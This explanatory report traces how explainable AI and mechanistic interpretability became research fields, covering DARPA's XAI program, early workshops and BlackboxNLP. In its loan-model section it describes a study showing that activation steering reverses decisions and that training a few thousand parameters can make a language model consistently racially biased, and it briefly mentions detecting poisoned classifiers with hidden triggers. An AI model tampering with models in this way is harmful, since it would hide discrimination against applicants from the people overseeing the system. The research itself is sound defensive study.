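# How Explainable AI and Mechanistic Interpretability Became Research Fields: Milestones from 2016 to 2026

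## What interpretability research is and what counts as a milestone

Interpretability research aims to help people understand how a machine-learning model works or why it gave a particular output. This is difficult because programmers choose a training procedure instead of writing the model's rules themselves. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the model fits its data. A developer can read every one of those numbers and still not know why the model approved one loan and refused another.

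Organized work on the problem grew in two waves. The first, from about 2016, was called explainable AI, or XAI. It formed around workshops at machine-learning conferences and a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. The second wave, mechanistic interpretability, got its name in 2020 and has close ties to the frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train the most capable AI models.

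### Two explanations of one refused loan

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a model's decision by describing what would have changed it, which it called a counterfactual explanation. For example, a bank could tell a rejected loan applicant that their income was £30,000 and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. The general form is that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and would have returned *p*′ if they had had the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on. Ideally, the new values are as close as possible to the original ones. The applicant can check the income figure, contest the decision or aim for the higher income next time, without knowing how the model works.

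A single counterfactual may depend on a fact that is correct and that the applicant cannot change, so Wachter and colleagues suggested offering several. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act set requirements for telling applicants the reasons for certain credit decisions, according to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026).

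An account of the model's internal computation would show which parts of the network detected the income on the application form, how later parts used it to reach the verdict, and whether anything else on the form, such as the applicant's name, had any effect inside the network. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied the effect of names in language models acting as mortgage underwriters. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications; within each pair, the finances were the same and only the name differed, with one name associated with Black applicants and the other with White applicants. Their main test model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, showed no racial difference in its approval rates or in its confidence.

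Its internal activity did differ. At each layer of the network, Tripathy and Buckmann took the average activity for the Black-associated names and subtracted the average for the White-associated ones. The gap widened all the way to the second-to-last layer. To find out whether it could affect decisions, they added it back into the running model:

*h̃* = *h* + *dαμ*

Here *h* is the activity at one layer, *μ* is the average gap, *d* (+1 or −1) sets the direction of the push, and *α* sets its strength. At sensitive layers, the push reversed nearly all decisions. It worked well in one racial direction and poorly in the other, and in a second model, Qwen2.5, the stronger and weaker directions were swapped.

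If such a model refused an applicant, a statement about income could be true and still tell the applicant nothing about this. The experiment does not show that ordinary applicants were harmed, because outcomes were equal until the researchers intervened, at strengths of 5 to 40 times the average gap. The practical worry is tampering, since Tripathy and Buckmann could make the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer. They also tried to trace the racial signal with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's internal activity into many separate features, with only a few active at once, but could not link the signal to any specific feature.

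### The main terms

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a paper for an early workshop on the subject, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable even though the term had no formal technical meaning. Lipton separated transparency, which means some understanding of the mechanism by which a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which can be informative without revealing that mechanism.

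A post-hoc explanation is made after training, for a model that was not built to be understandable. The alternative is to choose a simpler model. Lipton gave the example of FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which used logistic regression (essentially a weighted sum of factors) and cited interpretability as a reason. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) names LIME as a pioneering post-hoc method. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. For the refused loan, that simple model might show that income counted heavily and the length of the credit history hardly at all. It approximates the original model only for applications similar to that one, and may be badly wrong about others.

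A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. One common method estimates how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) compares the result to a real estate agent who attributes the price of a house to its roof and backyard but never explains how they set the price. Different saliency methods also often disagree, so it is unclear which of them, if any, to believe.

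In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha defined explainable AI more broadly, as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. They had in mind users who rely on the system's output, such as intelligence analysts.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer the computations inside a neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts work as mechanistic interpretability only if it engages with the model's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. The mortgage experiment does both. A central idea is the circuit, a group of connected components that carry out an identifiable task. In a loan model, a circuit might be the few components that compare the applicant's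 income with the size of the loan. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) argued that researchers could find meaningful algorithms by studying the connections between neurons.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, were also studying the internals of language models. This work, called NLP interpretability, has had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018.

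These areas overlap. Researchers can apply saliency methods to a network's inner layers as well as its inputs, and a tool that only finds correlations can become part of a mechanistic study when they use its findings to intervene on the model, as Barez and colleagues point out.

### Before 2016

Explanation was already a research problem in the 1970s, when the leading AI programs were expert systems, which reasoned with rules taken from human specialists. The usual example is MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford. Wachter and colleagues reprint one of its rules for identifying bacteria: if the organism is Gram-negative (a staining result) and round (coccus), there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is Neisseria. These programs reached a conclusion by applying rules in sequence, so they could display the sequence as an explanation. Other early explanations consisted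 of prewritten text, according to *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems Using Competitive Learning Techniques* (2023).

These explanations were easy to produce because people had already done the hard part, such as looking at the bacterium and entering "coccus" so that the rule could apply. Gunning and Aha judged that the early systems were too brittle for real-world use and didn't meet users' needs, since a summary of a program's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation on its own.

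A neural network has no written rules to display, and the people who studied networks started by asking what they represent. Barez and colleagues trace this work back to 1969, when Minsky and Papert worked out which functions particular networks could represent. In 1986 Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread the representation of a concept over several units. In 1991 Elman followed the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word, using a statistical method that reduces many measurements to a few main directions of variation. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualized what an image classifier had learned and found edge detectors in the early layers and responses to more complex patterns in deeper ones. Soon afterwards other researchers inspected individual neurons in language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a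 line. These early studies did not establish a distinct field, and for years research on language and research on vision often proceeded separately.

Two reviews, *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), credit the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004). The phrase did not come directly from either tradition. In the 2004 paper, it and the abbreviation XAI refer to a feature of Full Spectrum Command, a computer game for training US Army officers. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers, and after a mission can click on any of them and choose questions about what the platoon was doing. The designers worried that players who could not follow the soldiers'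 behavior would feel that their orders had no effect or blame the software for their own mistakes.

It is hard to establish that nobody used the term "explainable AI" before van Lent and colleagues, who cited a forerunner called the Explainable Expert System. The simulated soldiers in their system followed hand-written task procedures, so in 2004 the term referred to explaining a program whose rules people had written. DARPA later applied it to models that learn from data.

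### Kinds of milestone

A phrase in a paper does not make a field. An institutional milestone is a datable event that gives a field a lasting structure, and the various kinds are evidence of different things:

- A workshop is a short meeting, usually attached to a larger conference. It costs little to start, so a single edition shows interest and only a run of editions shows a community.
- A funding program shows that somebody with a budget thought the problem worth paying for. It normally has an end date.
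- A journal depends on a steady supply of papers, and of people willing to edit and review them.
- A dedicated company team shows that an employer will pay salaries for the work. The same employer can close the team.
- A separate conference shows that the subject can attract people without a larger host.
- A textbook shows that an author considered enough of the material settled to teach.
- A university course brings in newcomers, including students who would not have found the subject by themselves.

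Publication counts measure how a field grows but do not identify when it was founded. One way to summarize them is doubling time, which is how long the yearly number of papers takes to double at a constant growth rate.

### Why one event has several dates

DARPA formulated its XAI program in 2015 and posted the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on August 10, 2016. The program's manager, David Gunning, briefed prospective bidders the next day, and proposals were due on November 1. Work began in May 2017, and the program ended in 2021. The program's start can reasonably be dated to 2015, 2016 or 2017.

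The first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning met in New York on June 23, 2016, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). DARPA had already formulated its program but didn't announce it until seven weeks after the workshop, so which came first depends on whether the program is dated from its formulation or its announcement.

Publication dates cause smaller confusions. The organizers posted the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) on July 8, two weeks after the meeting, and revised them on July 27. The *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017) is dated August 8, two days before the meeting in Sydney. This report therefore names both the event and the kind of date. For example, DARPA *announced* its program in August 2016 and *started* it in May 2017.

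### Short chronology, 2004 to 2026

| Date | Event | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| July 25–29, 2004 | Conference with the paper by van Lent and colleagues | Meeting |
| June 23, 2016 | First ICML interpretability workshop | Meeting |
| August 10, 2016 | DARPA's XAI program | Announcement |
| December 2016 | Interpretability workshop at NIPS, another machine-learning conference | Meeting |
| May 2017 | DARPA's XAI program | Start of work |
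| 2017 | Studies of features in neural networks in the online journal *Distill* | Publication |
| 2018 | First BlackboxNLP workshop | Meeting |
| March 10, 2020 | *Zoom In* | Publication |
| July 17, 2020 | Fifth ICML interpretability workshop | Meeting |
| 2021 | DARPA's XAI program | End |
| 2022 | Study of "induction heads", a mechanism in language models | Publication |
| Mid-2024 | Sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters | Research result |
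| 2026 | Survey by Barez and colleagues | Publication |

People disagree about what founded the field. Some credit the academics who organized the workshops from 2016 on. Others say DARPA built explainable AI by giving it money, a name and a common program. Supporters of mechanistic interpretability can argue that their work was a new start, with its own aims and methods. Still others reject all three views and see a single field that has changed its name and favorite tools several times since the 1980s.

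## The case that academic workshops founded the field

Machine-learning researchers had already met to discuss interpretability and posted their papers online when DARPA published its call for proposals in August 2016. The case for crediting academics with founding the field rests mostly on these dates, since researchers were organizing meetings and arguing over definitions before the government money came. Some researchers' histories of the field explain its growth without mentioning DARPA's program, but they don't credit workshops either.

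### The ICML workshops

Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney organized the first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, in New York on June 23, 2016. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* contain 24 short papers. Several tried to simplify collections of decision trees or to learn short rules from data. Others offered ways to visualize what a model had learned or to explain any kind of model. Some covered applications, including breast scans, musical composition and a medical test in which the patient draws a clock. One legal paper discussed new European Union rules on algorithmic decisions and a "right to explanation". Both position papers described below cite that paper.

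The second workshop, in Sydney on August 10, 2017, had only nine papers, according to the *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*. Its announcement, ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, described the research as being for doctors choosing treatments, judges deciding on prison sentences and executives buying companies, who all increasingly relied on models they could not inspect. The listed topics included the psychology of how people learn concepts and methods for debugging a model.

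Seventeen papers followed in Stockholm on July 14, 2018. The *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2018) focus more on evaluating the quality of explanations. One paper proposed a benchmark for explanation methods, another examined how robust those methods are, and a third studied whether a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it. The invited speakers included Cynthia Rudin, Barbara Engelhardt, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg.

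In 2019 the organizers merged their workshop with one on interactive data analysis to form ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019). Interpretability took up a little over two hours of the full-day program on June 14, and more than half of that time went to a discussion of a California law on pretrial detention. The two groups separated again in 2020, when ICML hosted both the fifth interpretability workshop, held on July 17 with seven organizers, and a second Human in the Loop workshop. The Human in the Loop series continued in 2021, when ICML listed none of the interpretability workshop's founders among its organizers.

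No sixth interpretability workshop has turned up, though the organizers may have continued under another name. Five editions in five years are still good evidence of a community. Kim and Varshney helped organize all five, which suggests that the series owed much to a few people.

### The two position papers

Lipton's paper for the first workshop is best known for separating transparency from post-hoc explanation. Lipton also asked why anyone wants an interpretable model, when researchers can measure accuracy without one. His answer was that people want one when the score a model is trained to improve differs from what they care about in use. An employer, for example, wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but can't easily turn ethics or legality into a number for a model to maximize.

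One of Lipton's examples became standard. Rich Caruana and colleagues had described a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would lose the treatment that had kept them alive.

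Lipton also divided transparency into three properties:

- *Simulatability*: a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that it will arrive at a single solution.

These distinctions suggest that a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, is not always more interpretable than a neural network, contrary to common belief. With enough inputs, nobody can work through a linear model either. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs processed so heavily that they no longer mean much. Even a readable weight can be misleading. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

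Lipton also warned that post-hoc explanations can mislead. A developer who adjusts explanations until users like them may end up with ones that are plausible but false, much as some colleges have attributed admissions decisions to "leadership" when they were discriminating by race. Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to specify what they mean and give evidence for the claim.

The second paper, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), was about what would count as evidence. It defined interpretability as the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers judged interpretability largely by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Kim was also one of the workshop's founders, so the paper came from within the group organizing the meetings.

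Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need explanations when their description of the problem is incomplete, which they distinguished from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is. But nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, so a test based on such a list will have gaps of unknown size, which an explanation can help people notice. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought explanations unnecessary where mistakes have no serious consequences, or where long use has shown that a system works, as in sorting mail by postal code.

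They then proposed three levels of evaluation. The last column of this table applies them to the refused loan.

| Level | Participants | Task | Possible test for a loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the real job | The real task, or part of it | Do loan officers catch more wrongful refusals when they see the explanations? |
| Human-grounded | Members of the public | A simplified task | Can people predict the model's decision from its explanation? |
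| Functionally grounded | None | A formal measure that stands in for human judgment | Does one method's explanation use fewer factors than another's? |

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence but take the most time and money. Functionally grounded tests are cheap, but they are informative only if the measure they use is valid. For example, if nobody has shown that people understand an explanation with four factors better than one with eight, reducing the number to four has not been shown to help anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore wanted researchers to use such measures mainly after experiments with people had validated them, and to match the type of test to their claim.

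Later meetings took up these questions. Papers at a NIPS symposium in December 2017 included one with "I know it when I see it" in its title and another on the promise and peril of human evaluation. The standards were harder to establish. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) credited both position papers with trying to clarify the field's aims and practices, and also called for rigor, using popular methods with technical shortcomings as case studies.

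### Meetings at other conferences

Kim also organized a NIPS workshop with Andrew Gordon Wilson and William Herlands, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems*, scheduled for December 9 in Barcelona (NIPS, 2016). Its description treated interpretability as a way to make discoveries and gave the example of a model that predicts crime. If researchers found that the model relied on the shape of clusters of past crimes, they would learn something about crime itself, which could lead to better public policy.

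A year later, on December 7, 2017, Wilson and Herlands organized a symposium in Long Beach, California, with Caruana, Patrice Simard and Jason Yosinski. Its proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list 25 papers. In the symposium's description, also titled *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the organizers said they wanted to connect lines of research often pursued in isolation and planned to launch a challenge with new benchmarks for interpretable methods.

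The symposium is remembered for a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability at all, NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017). LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and was a professor at New York University, took the negative side. He argued that the important thing was to test a system thoroughly, and that people had used aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. Caruana brought up the pneumonia model. Test data from the same hospitals would contain the same misleading pattern about asthma, so a good test score would not expose the fault, but a person reading the model might notice it. The debate shows that the value of interpretability was still disputed at one of the main machine-learning conferences in 2017, and that the subject could attract prominent opponents.

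The first explainable AI workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) took place the same year, when the conference met in Melbourne from August 19 to 25 (IJCAI, *26th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). The workshop's website already had a reading list in May, and one submission, *Explainable AI* (2017), surveyed the listed papers to test the hypothesis that the social sciences had too little influence on the field. The workshop brought in people who worked on kinds of AI other than machine learning. It met again in Stockholm on July 14 and 15, 2018. The announcement, ILLC's *Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2018), invited work on any AI technique and described the purpose of an explanation as improving the user's performance on a task. The third ICML workshop also met in Stockholm on July 14.

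Smaller groups were organizing too. Researchers in Dundee, Scotland, published the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Explainable Computational Intelligence (XCI 2017)* in September 2017.

### BlackboxNLP and the ACL track

Language researchers built the most durable of these venues. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen organized the first BlackboxNLP workshop at a large NLP conference in October 2018 and reported on it in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019). They received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up. Many of the ideas came from linguistics, psychology and neuroscience.

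The workshop's best paper award went to a study of how a language model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural, which it needs to choose between "is" and "are". The researchers trained a small classifier to read this information from the model's internal activity. Where the classifier made mistakes, they adjusted the activity toward the right answer, and the model's own predictions improved. Another submission showed that such classifiers could also do quite well on a network with random, untrained parameters. Alishahi and colleagues pointed out that a successful classifier may have learned the pattern on its own instead of finding it in the model.

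Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of research on how language models work internally, wrote that BlackboxNLP immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Many of the workshop's researchers had previously struggled to find an audience. In 2020 ACL added a track called "Interpretability and Analysis" to its main conference, so researchers no longer depended on a workshop to present their work. The workshop continued, and the *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop* appeared in November 2024. By then, researchers who called their work mechanistic had also been studying language models for some years.

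### What the dates can prove

The first ICML workshop met 48 days before DARPA issued its call for proposals, so the call cannot have prompted the research presented there. DARPA had formulated its program in 2015, so the workshop cannot have prompted that either. Both were more probably reactions to the success of neural networks whose workings nobody could follow.

That shows a community existed before DARPA's money, but not what made it grow. Only the two 2016 meetings described here took place before work on DARPA's program began in May 2017. The others, held later in 2017 and from 2018 to 2020, took place while the program was running, so the number of papers or participants at them isn't enough to separate the effect of the funding from other causes.

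The IJCAI workshop is the weakest evidence for independence. David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory hosted the first workshop's website and was still opening workshop sessions in January 2021. He and Gunning also wrote the 2019 account of DARPA's program. BlackboxNLP is stronger evidence because its growth has another plausible cause. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect that growth with the Transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017 that soon dominated language tasks and made many people curious about how it worked.

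Other histories also look beyond DARPA. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, gave three reasons why research on explanation re-emerged in 2016: developers of neural networks needed tools to explain their results, the European Union had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, and industrial users wanted explanations for safety-critical systems. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in a short history also called *Interpretable Machine Learning*, dated the field's takeoff to around 2015, based on papers and Google searches. That date counts against the workshops' claim as much as DARPA's, because if interest was already rising in 2015, the organizers in New York were responding to it.

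In early 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim found more than 20,000 publications related to interpretability from the previous five years on Google Scholar. A search that broad must include many papers only loosely related to the subject, but a large literature clearly existed before the first workshop. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that the field urgently needed better standards, citing the European rules and the growing volume of research, but not DARPA.

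*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey by Rudin and colleagues, would reject 2016 as a founding date for a different reason. It dates the term "XAI" to about that year and defines explainable AI as the study of approximations to black-box models. It treats designing models to be understandable from the start as a separate field, with roots in the expert systems and decision trees of earlier decades. The ICML workshops accepted both kinds of work, so by this account they brought two fields together without founding either.

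Some surveys put DARPA first. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) dates the launch of the agency's program to 2015 and calls it the first sign of the new interest. DARPA comes first only if the program is dated from its formulation. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) lists the program, the IJCAI workshops and the NIPS panels side by side as signs of growing attention.

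The academics' claim to have founded the field is weakest when it comes to the field's name. The organizers in New York called their subject "interpretability". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada for the view that "XAI" became popular among researchers only after DARPA used it.

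## The case that DARPA's program built explainable AI

The argument that DARPA built the field of explainable AI rests mainly on the work it funded, though the agency also made the name well known. It hired twelve research teams for a four-year program, made machine-learning researchers work with specialists in how people use computers, and funded experiments with thousands of participants to test whether explanations helped them. The main objection is that members of several teams had published on the problem before DARPA hired them.

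### Dates and organization

DARPA formulated the program in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the program's software toolkit. DARPA issued the call for proposals on August 10, 2016, and briefed bidders the next day. The teams held their kickoff meeting on May 9–11, 2017, according to Gunning's program update that November. They had 18 months to demonstrate prototypes (phase 1) and another 30 months to improve and test them (phase 2). The first formal evaluations took place in the fall of 2018, and the program ended in 2021.

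In the call for proposals, Gunning set two kinds of problem, each based on a job in the Department of Defense. In data analytics, an intelligence analyst searches a large collection of video, images and text. A system might flag a video clip because it seems to show people loading two trucks, and the analyst has to decide whether to report the clip, investigate it or dismiss it as a false alarm. In autonomy, an operator sends a simulated drone on missions, reviews the drone's explanation of its actions, and decides which tasks to give it next. The drone learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for some actions.

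Eleven teams built explainable systems. Three worked on both autonomy and data analytics, three only on autonomy and five only on data analytics. Universities led seven of the teams: Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, Texas at Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers. Charles River Analytics, PARC, SRI International and Raytheon BBN led the other four. Their partners included researchers in Canada, India, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

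DARPA controlled this work much more than a workshop organizer controls submitted papers. Gunning told bidders that each team needed both a machine-learning group and a human-computer interaction group. The agency offered contracts and similar agreements but no grants, and required monthly reports, regular demonstrations and working software with its source code. It also ruled out proposals that would mainly make small improvements to existing practice.

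The twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. It reviewed research in psychology and the philosophy of science and produced a model of what happens when a system explains itself. As Gunning and Aha describe it, an explanation changes the user's idea of how the system works, called a mental model. A more accurate mental model should help the user perform better with the system and trust it only when it deserves trust. Evaluators can test each step separately.

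DARPA chose the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator without competitive bidding. In phase 1, however, the teams chose their own test problems and ran their own experiments, using a framework the laboratory had prepared with IHMC's help.

### Three technical strategies

The program started from a supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrated it with a graph on which deep learning was the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees were the reverse. They called the graph "notional", meaning it didn't plot measurements. Lipton's workshop paper had already questioned such simple rankings. DARPA wanted methods that were both more accurate and more explainable, and Gunning suggested three strategies.

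*Deep explanation* means modifying a neural network, or adding another network to it, so that the system produces explanations. In one example from Gunning's 2017 update, one network identifies a bird in a photograph as a downy woodpecker, and another writes that it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. This description may be true of the bird without being the reason for the classification, because the first network could have relied on something else, such as the tree behind the bird. Raytheon BBN's team tried to tie the explanation more closely to the network's internal activity by matching individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could justify the answer "bicycle" by pointing to the neurons that had responded.

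*Interpretable models* are models that people can understand without a separate explanation. The University of Texas at Dallas team used a family of probabilistic models, which includes decision trees, to recognize what people were doing in cooking videos. Users could explore the model, correct it and add their own background knowledge.

*Model induction* means experimenting on an existing model and using the results to build a simpler one that explains it. LIME works this way. Charles River Analytics looked inside a network for signs of concepts a person would recognize. For a pedestrian detector, the concept might be a pair of legs. It then added or removed those concepts, recorded how the network's output changed, and built a model of cause and effect from the results. The software turned this model into a short narrative for the user.

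Rutgers explained a model through examples. Its system could justify labeling a face as angry, for instance, by showing similar faces from the training data, along with some dissimilar ones. The researchers treated this as a teaching problem and looked for the few examples that would teach a person the most about the model.

### What the program cost

Two DARPA budget justifications, *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) and *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), give figures for four fiscal years. A US fiscal year begins the previous October, so work started in the eighth month of fiscal 2017.

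| Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.090 million | Actual |
| 2018 | $17.446 million | Actual |
| 2019 | $18.830 million | Enacted; year still in progress |
| 2020 | $26.050 million | Requested |
| **Total** | **$73.416 million** | Mixed |

The $73.4 million total includes a request for 2020 and leaves out fiscal 2021, the program's last year, so it is not the final cost. DARPA's requests of $18.446 million for 2018 and $22 million for 2019 were later reduced by 5% and 14%. A similar reduction in 2020 would bring the four-year total to between $70 million and $72 million, not counting 2021.

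These amounts fit the original plan. Gunning had told bidders to expect 8 to 12 teams, each costing about $800,000 to $2 million a year. For eleven teams, that comes to $8.8 million to $22 million a year. In fiscal 2018 the program made up a quarter of DARPA's budget line for artificial intelligence and "human-machine symbiosis". The agency attributed the larger request for 2020 to further development, faster integration of the new methods into working systems, and more testing.

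### How the teams tested explanations

Gunning and Aha wrote that automatic measurement of explainability would be convenient, but that the real test of an explanation is whether it helps the person using the system. The evaluation plan therefore called for experiments with people under four conditions:

- *Without explanation*: participants do a task with the explainable system but see only its decisions.
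- *With explanation*: the same system explains every recommendation, decision or action.
- *Partial explanation*: the system leaves out some parts of its explanations.
- *Control*: participants use a leading system that cannot explain itself.

If analysts catch more false alarms with the explainable system than with the control system, the explanations may have helped them, or the explainable system may simply be more accurate. Testing the same system with its explanations hidden distinguishes between these possibilities. The partial condition helps researchers find out which parts of an explanation matter.

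Gunning and Aha listed six things to measure. The right-hand column of this table applies them to the drone operator.

| Measure | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Model performance | Does the drone complete its missions as well as one that cannot explain itself? |
| Quality of the explanation | Does the explanation meet criteria that researchers set in advance? |
| Satisfaction | Does the operator find the explanation complete and useful? |
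| Mental model | Can the operator predict what the drone will do in a new situation? |
| Task performance | Does the operator choose better missions for the drone? |
| Appropriate trust | Does the operator know when *not* to rely on the drone? |

The last measure matters because an explanation that operators like can still do harm if it persuades them to trust a faulty drone. Gunning's original list also included "extra credit" for explanations that helped users correct the system's mistakes, though Gunning thought this was beyond most machine-learning methods in 2016.

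In the call for proposals, Gunning also described three levels of testing. Developers would run automatic tests often, recruit paid online participants perhaps once a month, and hold more intensive studies with harder tasks once a year. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a similar hierarchy several months later, in early 2017. DARPA was therefore thinking about standards of evidence at least as early as the academics were, though Doshi-Velez and Kim may have developed the idea independently.

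### What the experiments found

Turek, the program's manager, summarized the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021. The studies had 12,700 participants. About 10,800 (85%) took part unsupervised, for example through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 through the experiments in person or by video call.

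Participants preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. That preference alone is weak evidence that explanations are useful, since people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their work.

Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help. An analyst who can see at a glance that a clip shows two trucks gains nothing from an explanation that describes their wheels. Understanding an explanation also takes effort, which Turek reported could make people perform worse. Designers therefore have to find tasks where the help is worth the effort.

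Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. A person who accepts every recommendation does well as long as the recommendations are right, so an experiment in which the AI rarely makes mistakes may underestimate the value of explanations.

Turek added that the measures can change over time, so results from one short session may not hold for someone who uses a system every day. The slides help identify the conditions under which explanations can work, but they do not show how often explanations work, because they omit effect sizes and the number of studies in which explanations made no difference.

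Some individual projects had more specific results:

- At Berkeley, researchers used an explanation method to improve an image classifier. The method finds the part of a picture on which the classifier relied and compares it with the evidence behind similar decisions in training. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.
- Rutgers and GE Healthcare gave radiologists example images to explain how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. The radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at identifying the condition itself.
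- Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detection systems did alone.

The Berkeley result is a small piece of evidence against the trade-off shown in the program's graph, since a technique developed for explanation made the classifier more accurate. But the gain came from one piece of software checking another, so it isn't evidence about users. The Rutgers result suggests that the radiologists had learned how the algorithm behaved. That would help them notice its errors, but the result doesn't show that they made better diagnoses.

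Predicting what a system will do is also a less reliable test than it seems. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, a group that includes Margaret Burnett of DARPA's Oregon State team, warn that traditional ways of scoring these predictions can give misleading results. One likely problem is that a right-or-wrong score treats a near miss the same as a wild guess. In a study with 69 participants, they used a newer measure to find out whom an explanation helped and when. An average across participants can hide this, because an explanation may help some people and confuse others.

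### What fell short of the 2016 plan

In his call, Gunning asked the psychology team for a *computational* model, a program that could predict how well an explanation would work before anyone tested it on people. Developers could then have improved explanations without running an experiment each time. The schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019 instead listed a "theoretical model of explanation". DARPA's March 2019 budget document still mentioned a computational model, so the agency may not have formally dropped the goal. Turek's summary of results, however, does not include such a model.

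The plan for common tests also became looser. Gunning had wanted the government evaluator to set problems for all the teams in phase 2, and suggested that bidders think of problems that might grow into an open international competition. By 2019, Gunning and Aha described phase 2 as a series of tests on problems that the developers and the evaluator would select. Turek reported the results project by project, without ranking the teams or the three strategies. A shared benchmark could have given later researchers a way to measure their own methods.

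In 2021, after four years of work, the program's manager, Turek, again presented a graph of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, this time with the program's new techniques added. The graph illustrated the program's central technical goal, but it was still a sketch, labeled "notional".

Turek's findings also suggest that explanation was not always the best way to earn trust. The Berkeley team let users give a self-driving system advice as written rules, which added knowledge the algorithm had missed. The ability to give advice increased trust significantly more than explanations alone did. In the 2016 plan, correction by users was only something to attempt "perhaps", after the main work of explaining.

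### What already existed

The name predates DARPA's program. The reference list in Gunning's call includes the 2004 paper on simulated soldiers and a 2006 paper called *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Gunning and Aha explained that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted to emphasize explanations that people could use, and the psychology behind them.

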